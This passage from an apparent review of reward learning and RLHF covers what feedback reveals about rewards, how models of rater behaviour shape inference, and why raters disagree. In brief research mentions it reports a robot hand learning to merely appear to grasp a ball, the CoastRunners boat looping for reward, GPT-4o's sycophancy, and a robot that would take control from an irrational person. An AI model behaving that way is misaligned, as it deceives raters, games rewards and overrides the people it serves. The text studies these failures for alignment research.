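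This precision comes from the rater's mistakes. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of the options, which may not be enough to determine what a system should do. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 2 and 3. The order is the same in both cases. But if a system must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two, the gamble has an average reward of 1.5, so the system should take it in the first case and refuse it in the second. Asking the rater to compare gambles would show which set of rewards is right.

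The table gives Skalse and colleagues' main results. It leaves out the rewards for steps that never occur in the data, which remain undetermined in every row.

| Unlimited feedback | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing the average |
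| Comparisons of whole behaviours by a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping that gives every starting point the same potential |
| Comparisons of whole behaviours by someone who never errs | At least the same, plus the scale of the rewards |
| Comparisons of gambles between whole behaviours by someone who never errs | The same, plus the scale of the rewards |
| Comparisons of fragments by a Boltzmann-rational person | Nothing more |

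These are limits on what any method could learn, and real methods will do worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the results for Boltzmann-rational raters depend heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes.

### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback makes the same action best. This is largely true for a system that stays in the environment where it learned. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited demonstrations, or unlimited comparisons by a Boltzmann-rational rater, contain enough information to find the best behaviour there. The main exception is comparisons by a rater who never errs, because of the problem with gambles.

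Ambiguity in feedback that is harmless now can matter when conditions change. For example, two commuters, Ana and Ben, can each take either a main road or a shortcut over a level crossing that is closed half the time. The main road is worth 0.5 to each of them. Ana doesn't mind waiting for trains, so the shortcut is worth 1 to her whether the crossing is open or closed. To Ben, it is worth 2 if the crossing is open and 0 if it is closed. Both value the shortcut at 1 on average and take it equally often, so a navigation app can't tell them apart by their trips. The app doesn't need to tell them apart yet, because the shortcut is better on average for both.

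Then the train timetable changes, and the crossing is closed 90% of the time. The shortcut is still worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1 to Ana, but only 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2 to Ben, who would now be better off on the main road. If the app had explained Ben's trips with Ana's rewards, it would keep sending him to the crossing.

More extreme errors are possible. Rewards of 14.75 for an open crossing and −12.75 for a closed one also average 1 under the old timetable, but make the shortcut worth −10 under the new one. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, then for any value, some reward function fits all the old demonstrations perfectly and gives the action that value. The system's behavior then depends on how its learning algorithm chooses among these reward functions.

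The proof requires that rewards can depend on how an action turns out. Many researchers assume that rewards depend only on the situation and the action, which removes this kind of ambiguity. But that assumption would be wrong for Ben, unless the data recorded waiting at the crossing as a separate situation.

Potential shaping can also do harm if the discount changes. At a discount of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the two reward functions for the path from A to C give totals of 0.5 and 2.5, so an alternative worth 1 is better than the path under the first but worse under the second. Economists have long faced a similar problem. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules shift when government policy does, so a model fitted to their past behaviour can fail to predict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite his argument as a reason to look for people's actual rewards rather than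 just any rewards that match their behaviour.

RLHF itself moves a language model's answers away from those that raters compared. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested 25 reward models trained with different random seeds. They performed about equally well on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data, especially when the reward models were built from language models with different pretraining seeds. As RLHF went on, the reward models disagreed more about the answers, and the trained language model became closely fitted to the reward model that had scored it. The reward models learned from limited data, so more comparisons might have removed some of the disagreement. Still, a good score on familiar data did not show which of the 25 would be reliable later in RLHF.

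Averaging several reward models is a common precaution, but it only helps with errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training on its average score converges to the behaviour favoured by the scoring the models have in common, whether or not that scoring is correct. If every model scores long answers one point too high, their average does too. Developers often build ensembles from a single base model, which makes shared errors more likely.

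Another option is to choose by convention one of the reward functions that fit the feedback. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track and a car that must then drive on city streets. Their method fixes the average reward in each situation under a reference way of acting, then estimates the rest. They reduced the effect of estimation errors on the new environment by solving for both environments together, and tested this in a simulator of sepsis treatment. But the convention is an assumption, and better estimation cannot show whether it matches what the drivers wanted.

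Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that Skalse and colleagues' framework gives only a yes-or-no answer. Two reward functions that fit the feedback may disagree about the best action even when the difference is trivial. Lazzati and Metelli instead calculate the most a choice could lose under any reward function that fits the feedback, and pick the choice that makes this loss smallest.

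In Ben's case, suppose the reward for each outcome is known to lie between 0 and 2. Under the new timetable, the shortcut could be worth anything from 0.2 to 1.8. If the app sends him on the shortcut, he could lose at most 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but if it sends him along the main road, he could lose as much as 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. If the app must pick one route, the cautious choice is the shortcut. That is the wrong route for Ben, but he loses only 0.3 by taking it. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large to accept, the feedback is inadequate and the developer should collect more.

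### Combining kinds of feedback

Each piece of feedback rules out some reward functions, so a system that uses several kinds of feedback keeps only the functions that fit them all. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds reduces the ambiguity whenever each can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot. But they found that, in a single environment, most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguity. With unlimited data, adding demonstrations to a Boltzmann-rational person's comparisons of whole behaviours would not rule out any more reward functions.

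The mix of feedback types matters more when data is limited. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops in a small grid world. With five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because a demonstration implies that the chosen route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point, whereas a comparison ranks only two. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least ambiguity, because people can compare any two behaviours, including two bad ones or two with different starting points. Emergency stops left the most ambiguity in both cases, because a stop shows only that the rest of one run was worse than standing still.

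Jeon and colleagues put this difference to use in eight grid worlds, where their system could choose which kind of feedback to request next. Demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the system knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, when it needed to refine its estimate. Using both combined the speed of demonstrations with the precision of comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this sequence as a common approach. Language model developers follow a similar one when they fine-tune on written answers before collecting comparisons.

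The ranking also depends on the task. In a second set of grids, which contained lava, Larian and colleagues found that randomly chosen emergency stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons. The simulated teacher pressed stop just before the robot entered the lava, which was by far the worst mistake it could make. Two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so comparisons might have done better if the researchers had picked pairs in which only one route did.

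### Observing people in several environments

The surest way to tell Ana and Ben apart is to watch them after the timetable changes. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each takes the shortcut 62% of the time under the old timetable. Under the new one, Ana still takes it 62% of the time, but Ben takes it only 43% of the time. The old trips show that Ben's two rewards average 1, and the new trips show that 0.1 times the first reward plus 0.9 times the second is 0.2, so the first must be 2 and the second 0.

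Cao and colleagues proved more generally that, when rewards depend on the situation and the action, observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discounts, identifies the reward function up to a constant. That constant doesn't affect any decision. In the task with 10 situations and 4 actions, the second environment raises the number of unknowns from 10 to 20, but comparing the two sets of behaviour gives 40 equations. If the environments are too similar, many of the equations repeat each other, and small errors in the data can produce large errors in the rewards.

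*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that, in its setting, observing one expert in one environment is never enough to identify the expert's preferences. It also proves that identification can fail when the environment includes things the experts cannot influence. For example, a driver may love sunshine, but their choice of route won't reveal this if every route has the same weather.

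An observer who can design the environments may need only a few of them. Amin and Singh (2016) showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the number needed to determine the reward, ignoring differences only in how it is written down, grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed. With ε = 0.01, going from 1,000 states to a million raises that number by only 60%. Few observers have such freedom, so Amin and Singh also gave a method for choosing well from a restricted set of environments.

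Larian and colleagues tested how much the choice of environments matters. They generated 50 layouts for each of their two kinds of grid, kept 10 back for testing, and let a simulated teacher pick the most informative layouts and feedback. A robot that learned from this feedback behaved perfectly in the test layouts of the plain grids, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used, and came close in the lava grids. The robot did worse in every case when the same amount of feedback was spread at random over the layouts. One kind of feedback was enough when the teacher chose the layouts well, so the choice of layouts seems to have mattered more than mixing kinds of feedback. But the teacher already knew the true reward, so the experiment shows that a small, sufficient set of feedback exists without showing that a system could find it by itself.

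Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed that advantage. Their system first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests demonstrations wherever they should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In their experiments, it needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments. This could save money where skilled demonstrators are expensive but changing the environment is cheap, as in a driving simulator that can easily make the road icy.

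Villin and colleagues also proved that the system's worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In an environment outside that set, some error may remain no matter how long the system learns. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the system knows how reliably the expert picks the better action. Being wrong about the expert adds an error that grows as the expert's behaviour falls further short of the assumed ideal.

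## How the inference depends on assumptions about the person

The results in the previous section assume the system has a correct model of how a person turns preferences into choices. Nobody has such a model of real people, who forget things, plan badly and misunderstand what they see. Their behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, so a system given only the behaviour has to infer both at once.

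### Separating wants from mistakes

Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, so even unlimited observation rules out no reward function.

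One of the alternatives reverses the person's true preferences. A rational person with reward function R behaves just like an anti-rational person with reward function −R, who always picks what they like least. In the Boltzmann rule, choices depend only on β × r, which stays the same if both signs are reversed. With β = 1, someone who values tea at 2 and coffee at 1 picks tea 73% of the time. With β = −1, someone who values tea at −2 and coffee at −1 also picks tea 73% of the time, despite preferring coffee. Watching Ana and Ben under a new train timetable was enough to tell them apart, but these two people would behave identically in every environment.

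The system also cannot find a safe compromise. For example, if the best plan under R is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0, a plan worth 7 loses 3 if R is correct. It loses 7 if −R is correct, because the best plan is then the one that R ranks last. The two losses add up to 10 for any plan, so at least one of them is 5 or more. In general, whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the largest possible loss.

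Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R). Turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two sign changes, so the shortest programs for the two pairs are almost equally long.

Some useless explanations are simpler still. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour regardless. In another, described by Ng and Russell, people are rewarded for whatever they do. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these contain little else. A sensible explanation also has to record the size of each mistake. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate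 than for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the sensible pair could be the shortest in a contrived one. Their result applies to languages in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code.

They also give a poker example in which both explanations are plausible. Alice has a full house, and only one of the 990 hands that Bob could hold would beat it, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to let Bob win to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that he has the one winning hand. An observer could distinguish these explanations by looking inside her reasoning, if the observer knew which parts of her brain represented the cards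 and which represented Bob's manner. An observer could also distinguish them by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but only by already assuming that she is fairly sensible.

### Assumptions that settle the question

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Developers can build such assumptions into a system.

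The simplest assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which makes β positive and rules out the anti-rational person. The earlier sections' methods that allow for mistakes rely on this assumption. But it treats mistakes as random, so a system may take a repeated mistake for a preference.

More detailed assumptions from psychology can help. Suppose someone sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening and switches it off every morning. Staying in bed is worth 5 points to them at 6 a.m., and getting up is worth 8 points at 7 a.m. If the system assumes that the person multiplies rewards by a fixed factor for each hour of delay, whichever option is better at 10 p.m. is still better at 6 a.m., so the system can explain the change of mind only as noise.

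A common psychological model, *hyperbolic discounting*, instead divides a reward by 1 plus the delay in hours. At 10 p.m., staying in bed is worth 5/9, or 0.56, and getting up is worth 8/10, or 0.8, so the person sets the alarm. At 6 a.m., staying in bed is worth 5/1, or 5, and getting up is worth 8/2, or 4, so the person stays in bed. One set of rewards explains both choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite methods by Owain Evans and colleagues that infer preferences together with biases such as hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning.

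The extra assumption allows the system to treat the evening plan to get up early as what the person wants, and switching off the alarm in the morning as a lapse. The behaviour alone doesn't require that interpretation, since some people may set an early alarm because they enjoy switching it off.

*Resource rationality* is the more general assumption that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. If so, many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts, and a system could predict them without a separate rule for each. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumption seems extremely difficult to apply in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They are more hopeful about learning the planner from data. One method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic mistakes. Another learns from tasks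 in which the person's goal is already known, which helps if people make the same mistakes in other tasks.

One very plausible assumption rules out the anti-rational person, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than it first appears. Deciding which parts of ordinary behaviour are mistakes is harder, and the decision has consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot designed to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

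Asking more people doesn't settle the sign either. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value, α_k, and model the rater's choices as follows:

P(rater k chooses A over B) = σ(α_k × (r_A − r_B))

A rater with positive trust usually picks the better option, and one with zero trust picks at random. A rater with negative trust usually picks the worse option, so the system can reverse their answers and learn from them. Hosseini and colleagues proved that if the raters' comparisons overlap enough and a convention fixes the scale and level, unlimited data determine the rewards and the trust values except for a shared sign. The system can therefore learn which raters agree with each other, but not which side is right.

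Their method chooses the sign of the rewards by assuming that reliable raters outnumber those who systematically pick the worse option. It starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the first update works much like a majority vote. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one adversarial rater, it found the right sign every time, but with one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it never did. When the researchers started from large random rewards instead, the method found the right sign in only 36% of the runs with a reliable majority.

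Real raters rarely choose the worse answer on purpose, but most of them could share a bias. The method would then treat the biased majority as reliable and discount or reverse the answers of raters who don't share it.

### What the person could choose and what they knew

Jeon and colleagues treat feedback as a noisy choice between options, an approach they call *reward-rational choice*. When a person pushes a robot's arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, and each push stands for the path the arm would have taken afterwards. This lets developers use comparisons, pushes and emergency stops together to estimate one reward function, and add new kinds of feedback without inventing a new method.

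The framework works only if the developer correctly identifies the options the person had. Suppose a robot's plan is either 3 points better than stopping or 3 points worse, and the system assigns each possibility a 50% probability. With β = 1, a person would leave the robot running 95% of the time if the plan were good and 5% of the time if it were bad. If nobody presses the off button, the system raises the probability that the plan is good to 95%. But if the person was in another room and couldn't press the button, the probability should have stayed at 50%.

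A person may also be wrong about what the system did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of a robot hand that only seems to grasp a ball. If the rater approves and the system assumes the rater saw what really happened, the system learns to seem to grasp the ball. Lang and Forré propose a *human belief model*, which represents what the rater thinks happened, so that the system can interpret the feedback according to that belief.

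Suppose a rater gives 10 points to a program that works and 2 points to one that works but has an obvious security flaw. A third program works but has the same flaw in a less obvious place, so the rater misses it and gives 10 points. A system that takes these scores at face value would conclude that hidden flaws don't bother the rater. If the system knows that the rater thought the third program was sound, it can infer that they value a working program at 10 points and a flaw at −8. It can then give the third program 2 points, as the rater would have done if they had noticed the flaw.

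This correction works because the rater noticed a flaw in another program. If they never notice one, their scores don't show how much flaws matter to them, and the ambiguity remains. The system also needs information about the flaw the rater missed and evidence that they missed it. If its model of the rater's beliefs is wrong, the feedback could become less useful than if the system had taken it at face value. People can also be wrong about their own behaviour, as when drivers misjudge their driving style.

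### What a comparison of two clips means

Even a rater who sees everything correctly can judge a clip in more than one way. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters compare the total reward collected in each clip, and most later work has done the same. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that raters instead compare the clips by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

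For example, suppose a car loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. A car near its goal drifts away for three steps, while another car, much further off, heads straight towards its goal for three steps.

| | Car near its goal | Car far from its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the goal at the start of the clip | 2 | 10 |
| Steps to the goal at the end of the clip | 5 | 7 |
| Reward collected in the clip | −3 | −3 |
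| Best possible total from the start | −2 | −10 |
| Total if the car drives perfectly after the clip | −3 − 5 = −8 | −3 − 7 = −10 |
| Shortfall | 6 | 0 |

Raters who judge by reward collected would pick each car half the time. With β = 1, raters who judge by shortfall would pick the second car 99.8% of the time. A system that assumes they judge by reward collected would have to conclude that the second car's steps earned more reward, although every step earned the same.

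The two ways of judging also give different results when luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has collected a large reward, but buying the ticket was still a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

To find out which model fits people better, the researchers had participants compare short clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a little for most moves. The researchers taught participants these rewards as amounts of money, so they knew what the participants were supposed to want. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its prediction error, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. The shortfall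 model scored 0.57 and the reward-collected model 0.62, which means they typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% and 54%. The shortfall model described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

When a system learned from small sets of these comparisons, the shortfall model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model. With large sets, both models led to near-optimal driving.

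Comparisons by reward collected can also fail to identify the best behaviour when the clips are equally long. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds 6 to every three-step clip, so no comparison changes. But a reward of −1 per step becomes +1, and the car would then do best by never reaching its goal. The stronger result for fragments in the previous section avoids this problem because it allows fragments of different lengths. Judgements by shortfall do change when the best behaviour changes, and Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify the best behaviour, even if the rater never errs.

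Systems that assume people judge by reward collected have nevertheless worked well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by shortfall, the system learns how far each action falls short of the best one and then uses that number as a reward. In the example, each step away from the goal gets −2 and each step towards it gets 0. These numbers are the true rewards after potential shaping. The best action in any situation gets 0 and all others get less, so a system that maximises them still behaves optimally.

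Estimation errors can cause problems when the learned numbers are used as rewards in a task with no fixed length. If a loop back to the same place has a learned total slightly above 0, the system gains by circling forever, like the boat in CoastRunners. If every loop has a total below 0, the system tries to end the task, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in small grid worlds. They compared using the learned numbers as rewards with taking the action that had the highest number. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding steps with a reward of 0 after the end of the task reduced the error but did not remove it.

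For chatbots, the same training code fits either interpretation. Developers usually treat each answer as a complete task and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that this would be harmless if raters judged by shortfall, because their choices would already account for the later conversation. To judge that way, raters would have to foresee where an answer will lead. OpenAI first attributed the GPT-4o failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, which suggests that users often do not look that far ahead when they rate answers.

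### Bringing raters closer to the assumed model

Developers could ask raters to judge in the way the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula to suit the raters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They displayed the reward collected or the shortfall beside each clip, trained people to calculate one or the other, or changed the wording of the question. The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" They instead asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgements by reward collected, or which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgements by shortfall.

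| Change | Aim: judge by reward collected | Aim: judge by shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training in the same game | Clear shift, but the learned rewards worked poorly | Clear shift |
| Training, then judging a new game | Clear shift | No shift |
| Rewording the question | Small shift | Slight shift, possibly due to chance |

Showing raters the numbers had a clear effect, but a developer who knew those numbers would already have the reward function and wouldn't need raters. Training raters is more practical, although the lessons on shortfall did not carry over to a new game about a spaceship. People who had learned to calculate shortfall reported more trouble concentrating, and the untrained group already judged roughly by shortfall, which left less room for improvement. Even so, the trained group's comparisons led to better learned rewards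 in the new game.

Rewording the question is easy, but the results are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. Instead, people shifted clearly towards judging the quality of the decision.

The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group. The researchers had taught everyone what to want, so they could check the learned rewards against the right answer, but the experiments don't show whether the same methods would work when raters bring their own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the methods to be most useful for language models that carry out long tasks, since the ways of judging differ little for single answers.

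They also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of judgement. Comparisons based on the reward collected would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and comparisons based on shortfall would show that buying a ticket is a mistake. A system could learn from both if each judgement were labelled with the question the rater had answered.

### How much error a wrong model causes

Some wrong assumptions about the person do little harm. Under the Boltzmann rule, the option a person picks most often gets the highest inferred value, whichever positive β the system assumes. A wrong β rescales the differences between the options' values but doesn't change their order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred rewards become misleading.

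A wrong assumption about how people discount future rewards can do much more damage. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.9 per step, so they are indifferent between 10 points now and 12.3 points in two steps. A system that assumes a discount factor of 0.5 would infer that the later reward is worth 40 points, because 40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10. It would still predict the person's choices perfectly, so the data would not reveal the error. If the later reward then became available immediately, the system would give up as much as 40 of the person's points for something worth 12.3.

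*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concluded that even a slightly wrong model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. This result is about possible errors, not typical ones. In Knox and colleagues' simulations, a wrong assumption about how raters judged clips made no difference to performance in 93% of runs.

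## Why raters disagree about the same answers

Developers usually pool comparisons from dozens or thousands of raters, who often prefer different answers to the same prompt. The usual form of the Bradley–Terry model treats these disagreements as random errors by people who want the same thing. If the raters have different tastes or interpret the prompt differently, that explanation is wrong, and hiring more careful raters won't remove the disagreement.

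### What divides raters

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined individual raters' verdicts in two datasets previously released with only the combined verdicts. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the gap between a rater's two scores shows which answer they preferred and how strongly. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

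The researchers called a pair divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of the pairs were divided, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the pairs that divided raters and sorted the causes into ten types in four classes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

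| Class | Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
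| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model spoke as the server and described itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it showed a command prompt and waited for input. The first would suit someone who wanted a character to talk to, and the second someone who wanted to practise database commands. The raters had to guess which of these the user wanted.

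In a MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. The request was clear and neither answer is wrong, but people wanted different amounts of help, so a rater's choice depends on how much they want to read.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, even though raters as a group tend to favour longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured both the shared tendency and the differences between people in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people from many countries had with 21 language models. On a common scale, the average effect of length on a person's ratings was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If these effects follow a bell curve,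 about 9% of people prefer the shorter answer when the other measured features are equal. A reward model that learns only the average would give these people longer answers than they want.

Raters can agree even less about creative writing. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when raters agree about as often as they would by chance, the majority vote depends on who happened to take part.

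### How much of the disagreement is error

The errors in the table are mistakes in the answers. For example, a user asked for an algorithm to solve a problem in number theory, and one answer recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. Raters can disagree about such an answer because some miss the mistake or because they differ on how much it matters. Errors played a part in 14% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, so most of the disagreement had other causes.

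Zhang and colleagues used their own judgement to separate raters' errors from differences in taste. Three of them independently labelled 50 disputed pairs of answers from each dataset. Their labels matched moderately well, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This method probably undercounts careless ratings, because two answers nearly always differ in length or format, and a researcher looking for a cause can mistake a careless click for a preference about either.

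People sometimes choose differently when they compare the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had originally called an answer only slightly better. Some of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from individual raters' inconsistency.

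Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked more closely at such changes. They found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had rated an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They sorted the cases by what the person had been rating:

- In 57% of cases, the content gave no basis for a preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
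- In 32%, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- In 9%, the person had apparently made a mistake. One person gave 47 points, and on another occasion 1 point, to a reply that just repeated the prompt.
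- The remaining case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

These shares describe only people who contradicted themselves, so they don't measure how common each problem is among all ratings. The sorting also relied on the researchers' judgement. Still, the results suggest that outright mistakes cause fewer contradictions than the lack of a settled view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly found that people were less consistent in repeated moral judgements about patients when they found the choice difficult.

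Inconsistent ratings do not always average out. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who were less consistent scored requests as less harmful, by an average of about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. It is unclear whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

Using experts does not eliminate disagreement either. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers in MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. This count is broader than Zhang and colleagues', which excludes pairs with only slight preferences. When the raters within each group agreed, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

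Jha also found that the majority verdicts of experts and crowdworkers differed about equally often whether one answer came from a much stronger model (51%) or the two models were closely matched (48%). This suggests that random slips are not the main cause of disagreement, because they should cause less of it when one answer is clearly better. The evidence is indirect, though, because a stronger model does not always write the better answer.

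A better estimate of error would compare how often raters agree with themselves and with each other on the same pairs. Random changes of mind lower both figures, while stable differences in taste lower only agreement with others. Most datasets do not allow this comparison because the same person rarely rates an answer twice. Another approach is to ask raters for their reasons. *EVADE* (2025) describes a method for doing this in a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Raters explain their labels, and a second round checks whether each explanation supports its label. If two raters give different labels with sound explanations, their disagreement is probably not an error.

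### One word with several meanings

Raters can also be careful and consistent but judge by different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Asking each rater again would not reveal the problem, since all three would repeat their answers. Developers need to clarify the question to fix this kind of disagreement, whereas a difference in values would remain however clearly they asked.

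The word "truthful" has the same problem. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed open-ended answers from 1,500 PRISM participants across 75 countries about how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by a friendly and supportive manner, at 23%.

Most people who asked for truthfulness simply used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained further had different ideas of what makes an answer truthful:

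- Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide.
- Others wanted reliable sources, preferably "the consensus of groups of experts".
- A smaller group wanted scientific evidence, or claims that had passed peer review or fact-checking.
- Some wanted facts that people dislike, and objected to "political correctness" or "censorship".

Suppose nearly all experts agree on a question, and one answer reports their consensus while another gives the dissenters equal space. A rater who trusts expert consensus would probably call the first answer more truthful, while one who wants to hear all sides might choose the second. Their comparisons would look like a disagreement about truthfulness, although both had asked for truthful answers. In one PRISM conversation, a participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and regarded the factually correct replies as propaganda.

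People also sometimes reward inaccurate answers without knowing it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 random conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two conversations, the participant had picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that ratings can favor inaccurate answers even though people sincerely say they want accurate ones.

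Participants disagreed on other matters. About 15% mentioned how human-like a model should be; of those, 57% wanted it to be human-like and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned safety limits, 65% were in favour and 23% against. Many wishes also had conditions that a comparison of two answers cannot record, such as that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

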